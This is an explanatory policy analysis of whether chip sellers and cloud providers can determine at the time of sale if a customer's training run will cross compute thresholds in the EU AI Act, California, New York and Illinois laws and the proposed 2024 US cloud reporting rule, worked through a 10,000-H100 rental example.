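# Verifying compute and capability thresholds at the point of sale

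## What must a seller of computing power find out, and why is the answer not yet known?

Several AI laws apply only to the largest models. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois each set a compute threshold, an amount of computation, and a company takes on extra duties when training one of its models uses more than that amount. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as whether it can give expert help with a biological weapon, and testing is needed to determine whether a model has reached it.

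The number of operations used to train a model is final only when training ends, and testers need a finished or nearly finished model to measure its capabilities. The companies that sell or rent the chips deal with the customer months earlier. That makes the sale an attractive place to check, but the seller would often be checking for something that has not happened yet.

The working example is a company's order to a cloud provider for 10,000 H100-class chips for 90 days. The H100 is a data-centre processor that Nvidia launched in 2022. Faster chips are on sale as of 2026, but people still use the H100 as a unit of computing power. The order gives the company's name, the number of chips, the period and a means of payment, but it need not give a purpose.

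### What the chips do, and how to count it

Training sets a model's parameters, the many numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer runs large amounts of text or other data through the model, and software adjusts the parameters a little each time. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on a smaller and more selective set of data. Reinforcement learning, another common late stage, adjusts the model according to scores for its answers. Inference is the use of the trained model, as when a person types a question and the chips compute a reply. The same chips can do all of this, so the order would look the same whether the customer was training one big model, training forty small ones or serving a chatbot to the public.

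FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one piece of arithmetic on numbers, while FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip can perform each second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total number of FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s its speed. The laws set their thresholds as a total number of FLOP, but a seller provides FLOP/s for a period of time.

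Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the conversion for an older Nvidia chip, the A100. Its peak rate is 312 trillion operations per second, so one chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10,000 A100s would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 operations and about a year to reach 10^26. Real jobs achieve only a share of the peak rate, and engineers call that share utilisation. The H100 is roughly three times as fast as the A100. At ordinary utilisation, the chips in our order would perform a few times 10^25 operations if they all spent the whole 90 days training the same model.

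### Who could check

A gatekeeper is any supplier who provides goods or services a developer needs and could run checks before providing them. The term covers more suppliers than "seller" suggests, and they have access to very different information.

- Chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD sell largely to server builders and to the biggest cloud companies, so the firm that will eventually train a model is often not their customer at all.
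- Server builders, such as Dell and Supermicro, assemble chips into machines and racks. They know the delivery address and the configuration.
- Resellers and distributors buy machines and sell them on, sometimes across borders.
- Data-centre operators let out space, power and cooling. The machines inside may belong to the tenant.
- Cloud providers rent out the chips themselves, by the hour or under long contracts. They and the data-centre operators together are compute providers.
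- Model hosts store finished models or run them for other people. They deal with a model after training, when its developer may already know how much computation it took.

A cloud provider is unusual among sellers because it keeps the chips after the sale. A reseller learns almost nothing more about its chips once they ship.

### The lines in the legal texts

According to Pistillo and colleagues, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in force anywhere, at 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the EU had adopted its AI Act, and three American states followed.

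The European Union's AI Act places its heavier duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* explains that the European Commission can also designate a model on other criteria, such as its number of parameters or the size of its data set. Under Article 51, in the copy at ai-act-law.eu, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when the cumulative computation for its training exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer may contest the presumption but, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), bears the burden of rebutting it. Exceeding the compute threshold is therefore neither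 necessary nor sufficient for a model to belong to the class, and there is no revenue test.

Recital 111 of the Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards the 10^25 threshold if they happen before deployment. They thought this was a mistake, because fine-tuning usually took around 1% of the computation of the main training run and is hard to measure when many downstream companies do it repeatedly. The 1% figure dates from before developers began using large amounts of computation for reinforcement learning, so the argument for excluding later stages of training is weaker now.

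The notification duty matters most for a sale. According to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a developer must tell the Commission within two weeks once it "becomes known" that a model has, or foreseeably might have, high-impact capabilities. That can happen before training ends because, in the Commission's words as quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, training a large model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". An order for 10,000 chips is such an allocation. A customer that places it to train one large model may therefore have to notify the Commission at about the time it signs with the cloud provider, but it has no such duty to tell the provider.

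These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them, including through fines, since 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*. The threshold may change, because the Act lets the Commission amend it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. In October, Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, still gave the threshold as 10^25 and cited a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above that level by June 2025.

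California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) has the full text. The act defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (broadly trained, general in its output, adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Later modifications can therefore bring a model over the threshold months after its first training run.

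A "frontier developer" is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power on it. The intention therefore counts only once training has started. A company that has planned a 10^26 run, raised the money and ordered the chips has not yet initiated training. On the plain wording, it becomes a frontier developer when the run begins, which for a rental like ours is some time after the sale.

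The text is less clear about a company that fine-tunes somebody else's very large model. The count for the *model* includes "the original training run", so a week's work on a few hundred chips could put the result over 10^26. The definition of the *developer*, however, depends on how much computing power "the person" has used or intends to use, which suggests that the original run would not count toward the company's total. The second reading seems better, but a seller could not settle the question from an order form.

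A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks of using their models internally. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, but only large developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

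New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Before the amendment, compute also determined who counted as a large developer; the legislature replaced that test with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definitions almost word for word, including "intends to use" and the $500 million test. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research. Unlike California's text, it has a definition of "person" that includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so several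 companies that split one training run could fall under the Act as one developer.

**Illinois.** Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The threshold is again 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, the revenue test is again $500 million, and "person" again includes groups acting in concert. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model with that much computing power, and omits the words about intention. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so it is arguable whether a developer a third of the way through such a run is covered. If it is not, the words "initiates the training of" would have very little effect.

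| Law | Line (training operations) | Position of a developer before the line is crossed | Revenue test | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25, as a presumption | Must notify within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross | None | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Covered once training begins, if it intends to use that much | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since 1 January 2026 |
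| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | As in California | As in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Covered once training begins, on the likelier reading | As in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |

Only a handful of models currently exceed the American compute threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The article also notes that the federal executive order on a voluntary regime for frontier models gives no compute figure and leaves the matter to the director of the National Security Agency.

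### Whom these laws bind

The four laws bind developers. The EU's term for the regulated company, "provider", means the provider of the model, not of the computing power. None of the laws requires a chip maker, server builder, reseller or compute provider to ask customers about their training plans, work out whether those customers are covered, or refuse to serve them. A cloud company that trains its own large models is covered as the developer of those models.

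A New York penalty clause comes closer to covering suppliers than anything else in the texts. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with a state office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the office may fine "any person" $1,000 a day for doing these things without a current filing. The clause probably covers only large frontier developers, since only they have to file, although a company that hosts another firm's model could be said to operate it.

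A seller's reasons for asking come from other rules, above all US export controls, which put duties on suppliers. Several proposals would extend such duties to compute thresholds. One argument for using compute as the measure was that suppliers could help confirm it. Heim and Koessler list among its advantages that outside parties such as compute providers can verify usage without exposing proprietary details. Their claim is about verifying computation that has already taken place, so it does not apply when a buyer places an order.

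### Three questions in one

The question "Is this customer over the threshold?" combines three questions, and their answers can differ for the same customer on the same day.

**Will this purchase produce a model above the threshold?** The answer does not exist on the day of the sale, when the customer has only a plan. Suppose our order yields 3 × 10^25 operations, all used to train one new model. That model passes the EU threshold around the thirtieth day. It does not pass the American threshold unless the customer adds more than twice that amount of computing from its own data centre or other sellers, or comes back next year for a long stretch of reinforcement learning. Suppose instead that the customer arrives with a model that already stands at 9 × 10^25. The same order takes that model over 10^26 after about a month, but the cloud provider sees the same 10,000 busy chips in both cases.

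The customer's engineers are the first to know how much computing power training will take, because they choose the size of the model and the amount of data and can estimate the total before they start. If the customer is subject to the EU notification duty, the Commission is the next to know. The seller can calculate the most computing power an order could supply from the number of chips and days, but the customer may train the same model using other orders too. The customer's plan may also change. Training runs fail, money runs out, and chips meant for training may end up being used for inference.

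**Is the customer already a covered developer?** This question already has an answer when the parties sign, because it depends on whether the customer has trained, or begun to train, a model of the necessary size and, for the heavier American duties, on what it earned last year. The customer knows the answer first. Outsiders can find out later, partly from public documents, because large developers have to publish their frameworks and New York's office will keep a public list of those that have filed.

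The answer can still change during an order. The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so during a 90-day order signed in December 2026, the relevant year changes from 2025 to 2026. A company whose revenue rose sharply in 2026 could therefore become a large frontier developer on January 1, 2027, without training a new model.

A seller also learns little about a purchase from knowing whether the customer is a covered developer. A well-known laboratory that rents 10,000 chips to serve its chatbot is a covered developer, but it won't use those chips to train a model. A new company with a billion dollars of investment and no products may be about to train a frontier model, but it isn't a frontier developer under California's definition until the training run begins, so a seller that checks only the customer's status would clear it.

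California's legislature seems to have seen the problem. It told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, in particular, how far a person can tell before training whether they will be covered, and whether parties other than the developer can verify the answer. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes which companies the law should cover as an open choice in its implementation.

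**Does the customer hold a model with a given capability?** A model gains its capabilities during training, but nobody knows about a capability until somebody tests for it. The first to do so is usually the developer or an outside tester the developer has given access. Sometimes a capability is discovered only after release. Capability is a better guide to risk than compute, but it is much harder to measure and cannot be measured early. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as a first filter, then testing capabilities to decide what precautions a model needs.

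It is also harder to say where a capability threshold lies. The state laws do not use capability to determine who is covered. Large frontier developers must describe their own capability thresholds in their frameworks, so two developers may set different thresholds for the same danger. The EU defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve.

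A company can also have a capable model without having trained it. If the developer has published the model's parameters, the company can download them and gain the capability without buying any training compute. If it then orders 10,000 chips, it may only want to run the model.

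## How much training can an order of chips support?

Engineers estimate training compute from either the planned model or the chips. The seller doesn't know the customer's planned model, but most of the numbers needed for the chip-based estimate are on the order form.

### Starting from the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token the chips make a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, and a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, put the forward pass at about two operations per parameter and the backward pass at about twice that. Each parameter therefore costs about six operations per token:

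training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

According to the formula, training a model with 300 billion parameters (3 × 10^11) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13) takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU threshold and about a quarter of the American one.

The formula leaves out some arithmetic, mainly the part that relates each token to the others in the same text. Erben and colleagues measured the effect for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. Only about 5% of that model's training used very long texts. The missing arithmetic grows with the length of the text, so the formula would underestimate by more for a model trained mostly on long documents.

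The inputs are easier to get wrong. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those count in the formula. If our 300-billion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, the answer would drop to 2.7 × 10^24, below both 10^25 and 10^26. The number of tokens must include repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the example of a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, or about 10 trillion tokens in all. Using the size of the data set instead would make the answer 164 times too low.

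### Starting from the chips

The hardware calculation is also a simple product:

training compute = chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × seconds

The seller knows the number of chips and the length of the rental, and can look up the peak rate. Our order is for 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. An H100's peak rate is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. The seller has to guess the utilisation, the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve. Chips lose time waiting for data to move through memory and for earlier calculations to finish, and Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the typical range for training language models. At 40%, the order supports about 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

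That would be enough to train the 300-billion-parameter model above, which would take about 79 days, but not quite enough for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained that model on 16,384 H100s, and our 10,000 would need about 111 days at the same 40% utilization.

The peak rate depends on the number format. A chip can store a number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and halving the length roughly doubles the operations per second. The thresholds don't adjust for this. The European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally whatever the format, and the American definitions cover integer or floating-point operations without distinguishing between bit lengths. (The export-control measure, TPP, multiplies speed by bit length, so it is about the same for both formats.) Counting equally has some technical justification, since a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally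 better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations, according to Erben and colleagues.

These are the totals for our order, in operations:

| Utilisation | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 60% | 4.6 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| 100% | 7.7 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

Every figure is above the EU threshold of 10^25, so even a badly run job could take a new model past it if the job had all the chips for the whole period. Only the figure in the bottom right corner is above 10^26. To reach that figure, the customer would have to keep every chip at 65% of its 8-bit peak for 90 days without a break, which is above the typical range.

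So a seller could make a good guess that this order will not produce a 10^26 model from scratch, but it could be certain only if it knew that the customer would use 16-bit numbers throughout. The order form does not give the format, and the customer can choose it after the rental begins. In 2025 Erben and colleagues described 16-bit training as the industry standard, at least publicly, and 8-bit training as promising, citing work by the Chinese company DeepSeek among others. Many jobs mix formats, which puts them somewhere between the two columns. Where different formats share the same chips and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the shortest format and accepting an overestimate, which is the safer error for a seller trying to rule something out.

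With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, our 10,000 chips would need about 293 days to reach 10^26. Training runs for the most advanced models usually last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, so a customer aiming for 10^26 would probably rent more chips rather than wait. The customer would need about 32,500 H100s to finish in 90 days. Clusters of that size are no longer unusual. xAI had 100,000 H100s at one site in Memphis by July 2024, enough to reach 10^26 in about a month at the same utilisation.

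### Why the order gives only a maximum

All of these totals assume that the customer trains one model on all of the chips, but the order doesn't show how the chips will be used. The customer may use them to run a trained model for the public, or to train forty models, each of which would get about 8 × 10^23 operations at 40% utilisation, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. It may also leave half of the chips idle because a data set is late. The order could therefore supply anywhere from zero to 1.5 × 10^26 operations of training compute.

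The size of an order can therefore sometimes show a seller that the customer won't reach a threshold, but no order is large enough to show that the customer will. An order for a million chips would show that the customer could train an enormous model, but the customer might use the chips to run a large chatbot service instead.

A seller can still usefully rule out orders that are too small to reach a threshold, and the calculation is simple because, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, compute providers already bill by the chip-hour. An H100 performs about 7.1 × 10^18 operations per hour at its 8-bit peak, so an order below 1.4 million H100-hours cannot supply 10^25 operations, and an order below 14 million cannot supply 10^26. A start-up that rents 1,000 chips for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours, well short of both limits. Our order comes to 21.6 million chip-hours, which exceeds both.

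These limits cover only the operations an order can supply, while the laws count all the operations that have gone into the model. The seller would have to add the operations already in the model to the maximum from the order and compare the sum with the threshold, but it knows only the maximum from the order. The start-up's 720,000 chip-hours could supply up to 5 × 10^24 operations. That would leave a new model below the American threshold of 10^26, but it could push a model that already stands at 9.6 × 10^25 over it. A seller can therefore prove that an order cannot reach 10^26 by itself, but it cannot prove that the order will not produce a model above 10^26 unless it knows where the model started and what other chips the customer has.

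### What is missing from the order form

Earlier training is probably the biggest gap. The customer may have done it in its own data centre, on another provider's chips or on the same provider's chips last year, and may have done it in pieces. A developer might, for example, train ten models with 10^25 operations each and join them into a single mixture of experts. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest piece, though they admit that a developer could hide operations by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. Under the European Commission's stricter guidelines, developers should count the compute used to train all the parameters they combine, which would make the total 10^26. A provider that had supplied the compute for one of the ten models would have seen an order a tenth of that size.

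The same rule covers a customer that starts from an existing model. If the customer trained that model, the earlier operations count. If another developer trained it, the EU applies a separate test, and the US position is unclear for the reasons given in the previous section. In all these cases the order may be small, because fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than the original training run.

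Long stretches of a reinforcement learning job resemble inference, even though they are part of training, because the model has to generate many trial answers to be scored. This is the same kind of work as serving a customer. The model-based formula also undercounts reinforcement learning, because it assumes one forward pass for each backward pass and reinforcement learning can need many. The amounts of compute are no longer trivial. In 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no case above about 14% of the main run's compute, apart from one small robotics model. DeepSeek later spent about 20% of the compute budget for its R1 model on post-training, the stages after the main run, according to Erben and colleagues.

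Synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has generated, is harder still for a seller to recognise. The European Commission's guidelines require a developer to count the forward passes that produced its private synthetic data, including the data it discarded. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. A customer could therefore rent our 10,000 chips only to generate training text and still add to the compute total of a model it trains elsewhere. If it makes the data publicly accessible, it need not count that compute, although the chips did the same work. The American definitions do not mention synthetic data.

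Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists distillation, reward models and synthetic data as uses of compute that matter for performance but that existing measures miss. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Reward models score answers during reinforcement learning. The European Commission's guidelines address part of the synthetic-data problem, but they do not require the developer to count the compute that went into the large model, and they leave out the training of reward models. Even a seller who calculates training compute perfectly could therefore clear an order for chips that will produce a very capable model.

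The rental may also run past the end date on the order form. If the customer renews our 90-day rental three times and keeps training the same model, the model's total training compute passes 10^26 during the fourth term. Each renewal would be for the same 10,000 chips and 90 days, so none would look more significant than the one before.

Other gaps make an order look more important than it is. If a run fails and the customer discards the first month's work and starts again, the remaining 60 days yield about 2.1 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. The European Commission excludes compute that helped only by teaching the engineers something, such as exploratory research, and the same reasoning should exclude an abandoned run that contributes nothing to the final model. The Commission also excludes tests of the finished model and calculations that the chips repeat to save memory, so some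 operations may not count even in a successful run.

### The developer's forecast

The customer can fill in most of these gaps before training starts. Heim and Koessler argue that developers already do, because a large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, and they want to know beforehand how long it will take and how much they will spend. At $1.80 per H100-hour, a price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024 and called optimistic, training on our order would cost about $39 million. An early estimate also helps with safety, because the developer can tighten its security before there is an expensive model to steal.

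This argument is based on incentives, and a comparison of forecasts with finished runs would strengthen it. Pistillo and colleagues also say that developers estimate training compute when planning, but Heim co-authored that article (and the study by Erben and colleagues), so it is not independent confirmation. The argument is still convincing, because it is hard to see how a company could book thousands of chips for a training run without working out roughly how many operations it needed.

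The EU bases its procedure on the same assumption. The European Commission's guidelines tell developers to estimate the total compute before they start the large pre-training run, the main run that gives a model its general abilities. If the estimate is above 10^25, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, they must keep monitoring their actual and expected compute use throughout the model's life, since later work by the same developer counts towards the same model. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes the method. Developers may use either formula, or another method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%, and they should document their assumptions.

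The seller has much less information. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, are generally optimistic about what compute providers could verify. They say providers have at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, but cannot check details such as the type of training data without access to the customer's code and data. The data on hardware use do not exist until the customer starts work, so the seller cannot use them at the time of sale, although they matter for metering afterwards.

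Suppose the customer in our example plans to train the 300-billion-parameter model and forecasts 2.7 × 10^25 operations. If the forecast is accurate to within 30%, the true figure lies between 1.9 and 3.5 × 10^25, safely above one threshold and below the other. If the seller knows only that all the chips will train one new model, its range runs from 1.5 to 9.2 × 10^25, because utilisation could vary threefold and the number format could double the result. Without that knowledge, the seller's range starts at zero. As the developer, the customer can forecast more precisely because it chooses the model, the data and the format, knows what training has already happened and can measure utilisation in a short trial.

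A developer can still be wrong about which side of a threshold it will land on. A forecast of 8 × 10^24 is below the EU threshold, but if the real figure is 30% higher, it will be 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it. The European Commission allows a 30% margin, but that figure is not a measurement of how accurate forecasts are. A developer that forecasts 7 × 10^24 and later decides to add half as much again in reinforcement learning will also cross the threshold, with a model it expected to stay below it. Pistillo and colleagues noted in 2025 that the industry had no standard for measuring and reporting compute. The EU's guidelines have since supplied one for the EU threshold, but they are not binding and do not govern the American count, so two careful developers could still report different totals for the same plan.

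The forecast may also come too late for the sale. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers typically decide how much compute a run will get three to four weeks before it starts, and can be sure that it will cross the threshold one to three weeks before. Their estimates are rough because they had little public information and reasoned partly from the economics of large investments. If a 90-day rental begins with the training run, the customer probably has a usable figure when it signs or soon afterwards. A laboratory that signs a three-year lease will have no forecast for most of the models it will train on those chips, because it will not yet have designed them.

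## Which laws have asked sellers to predict a customer's training run?

None of the four laws described so far requires a supplier to forecast anything, but two American measures would have. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers report foreign customers whose purchases might be used to train a large model. Later that year California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to find out what their biggest customers intended to do, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

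### The order of October 2023

Section 4.2(c) of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to propose reporting rules for American providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing on which customers run their own software. A provider would have to report when a foreign person did business with it "to train a large AI model" with capabilities that could help in malicious cyber activity.

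The order also gave an interim definition of such a model, until the Secretary replaced it. It covered any model that required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, housed in a single data centre with fast internal networking.

A cloud provider knows the size of its own cluster on the day of the sale, but it cannot forecast alone whether a customer's training run will reach 10^26 operations. Our customer's 10,000 H100s reach at most 2 × 10^19 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, a fifth of the order's figure for a cluster, which would take about 50,000 H100s to reach. If the customer's chips had a building to themselves, no model trained only there would meet the definition, however long the rental. If they were part of a linked hall of 60,000, the hall would be large enough to qualify, but the order did not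 make clear whether to count the whole hall or only the part the customer used.

### The proposed cloud rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published the proposal on 29 January 2024. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the training reports with identity checks that Executive Order 13984 had called for in January 2021. BIS relied on emergency powers for the proposal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

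For the identity checks, a provider would collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses it connected from. It would also collect the names of the customer's beneficial owners, the individuals who control it or own at least 25% of it. These details would not show what the customer planned to compute.

Separately, a provider had to file a training report on any transaction by or for a foreign person that it had "knowledge" of and that "results or could result in" the training of a model of concern. Executive Order 14110 had referred to customers who bought computing power *to train* such a model, so its test was the customer's purpose. The Department's test was whether the transaction could result in such training, which covers far more sales.

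As Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) explains, the report was due within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of the provider's learning about it. Apart from the customer's identity, it had to include:

- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- the expected start and completion dates
- information on training practices, including the model of chip
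- how the trained model's parameters would be stored and protected
- any security incidents in the past four years that had exposed a model's parameters or code, or caused other major damage.

For our order, the salesperson could fill in the chip model and perhaps estimate the dates of the run from the rental dates. Almost everything else would have to come from the customer, yet the provider had to certify that the report was "true, correct, and complete" and to correct any mistake within 15 days of discovering it.

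### Corporation A and Corporation B

The proposal illustrates the duty with four examples. In the first, Corporation A, a foreign company, signs an agreement to train a model on the computers of Corporation B, an American provider. The transaction is covered because the model's technical specifications meet the conditions for a model of concern.

In the second example, the roles are reversed, and Corporation A is an American company that invests in a foreign Corporation B and pays partly in computing credits. The transaction is covered because A has reason to believe that B intends to use the credits to train a model of concern. In the third, A agrees to train a model for B that does not initially meet the conditions. The transaction becomes covered when A changes the procedure or learns something new about the model's capabilities after training begins. In the fourth, the computers are in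 a building that belongs to Corporation C, and A, which does the training, has to report.

In all four examples, the company that must report already knows something about the model or the other party's plans. Our order form has no information about either. None of the examples covers such a sale, which is probably the harder case for a provider.

### A model nobody had defined

The provider also needed to know which models counted. The proposal defined a model of concern as one that could aid or automate some part of malicious cyber activity and that either met the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or had other "technical parameters of concern". The listed malicious uses include finding software vulnerabilities and spreading disinformation. Dual-use foundation models have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security,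 or could easily be modified to do so.

Nobody could apply the capability part of this definition on the day of our sale, because the customer had not yet trained the model. The Department planned to publish technical conditions later, in interpretive rules it would update as technology changed. It said these might include an amount of pre-training compute, but gave no number. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could capture transactions involving all sufficiently large models.

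If the Department had kept the 10^26 threshold, the provider's judgement would have been difficult rather than impossible. The provider could have started with the arithmetic in the previous section, though it has the same gaps here. Counting only pre-training compute would also have left out later reinforcement learning.

### What counts as knowledge

The proposal took its definition of "knowledge" from US export law. A person has knowledge of a circumstance if they know that it exists or is substantially certain to occur, or if they are aware of a high probability that it exists or will occur. The authorities can infer that awareness if the person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning facts. "Reason to know" and "reason to believe" are variants of the term.

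This definition suits a forecast because it covers future events and does not demand certainty. It also makes telling sales staff never to ask what the chips are for risky for a provider. But it doesn't plainly require them to ask. A salesperson who receives our order with no stated purpose has not disregarded any known fact, and it is debatable whether failing to follow up would be wilful avoidance. The preamble adds some confusion by describing the offence as failing to report a transaction that the provider "knows or should know" about. "Should know" could cover a provider that was merely careless.

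The words "could result in" also lower the standard. The provider only needs to be aware of a high probability that the sale *could* lead to a model of concern, rather than a high probability that the customer will train one. If "could" means bare possibility, anyone who sells enough chips to train such a model has the required knowledge once they read the order.

### Two readings of "could result in"

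Suppose the Department had set the threshold at 10^26 operations and our customer was foreign. Our order could exceed that only if the chips ran at a rate no real job sustains, but a literal reading of "could" would still cover it. Much smaller orders would be covered too, since even 1,000 chips for 30 days could push a model over the threshold if it was already close. The stopgap definition included a cluster test that would have excluded providers with small clusters, but the proposal's own definition left that test out.

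The preamble gives some support to the literal reading, since it describes reports on transactions that "could allow" a foreign person to train such a model. A cautious provider would also have had a strong reason to read the rule literally, because filing an unnecessary report would have cost far less than the maximum civil penalty. That penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction, or about $78 million for our order of about $39 million.

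The narrower reading, that a sale "could result in" training only when the provider has some evidence of a training plan, seems better. It fits all four examples and the report itself, which requires the operations and dates of a training run. If a foreign company rents 10,000 chips to serve a chatbot, there is no training run to describe, so the provider could not complete the report truthfully.

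But the narrow reading makes the result depend on what the customer chooses to tell the provider. Suppose our customer has already used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and wants to keep training it. The provider has to report the sale if the customer explains this, but not if the customer says the chips are for inference and the provider knows nothing to the contrary. The proposal prohibited false statements to the Department, including those made through another person, but it is doubtful that this would cover a lie to a salesperson that led to no report.

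The Department seems to have recognized that providers would need something between the two. It asked the public which "Red Flags", if any, should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a model that met the technical conditions. The proposal defined a red flag only as a sign of malicious cyber activity, and a large order is not one. If the Department had made order size a red flag, the provider would have known when to question an order, and our customer would have had to explain why it wanted 10,000 chips.

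The proposal also relied on information from after the sale. The third example shows that such information could trigger a report. Providers also had to tell the Department each year what tools they used to detect training runs that could produce a model of concern, but the proposal did not specify what those tools should measure.

### Resellers

American resellers counted as providers and had the same duties. Foreign resellers had 15 days to report a covered transaction to the American provider, which had to pass the report to the Department within 30 days of the transaction. The provider also had to make "all reasonable efforts" to ensure its foreign resellers complied, and had to suspend supply to any that did not fix a violation.

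This made the company closest to the final customer responsible for the forecast, which makes sense. If a foreign reseller places our order and rents the chips to twenty customers, the provider sees one very large buyer that will train nothing. Only the reseller sees the twenty customers, who have 500 chips each. Each customer's share could supply at most about 7.7 × 10^24 operations, and neither company could tell from the orders alone whether the customers were working together. The definition of a provider excluded foreign subsidiaries of American providers, but a subsidiary that resold its parent's capacity would presumably have counted as a foreign reseller.

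### The objections, and what became of the proposal

The 21 comments that the Department summarised in the proposal answered a September 2021 notice. They concern identity checks, because the training reports came two years later. Most commenters expected the checks to be a burden. Some thought malicious customers would know how to avoid them, and others feared that foreign customers would move to foreign providers if the government could restrict their accounts. Commenters also reported that providers did not all collect the same information before opening an account, though they normally required an email address and a payment method.

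The evasion objection is stronger against forecasts than against identity checks. A provider can check a customer's name against company records and bank details, but at the point of sale it has much less to check a stated training plan against.

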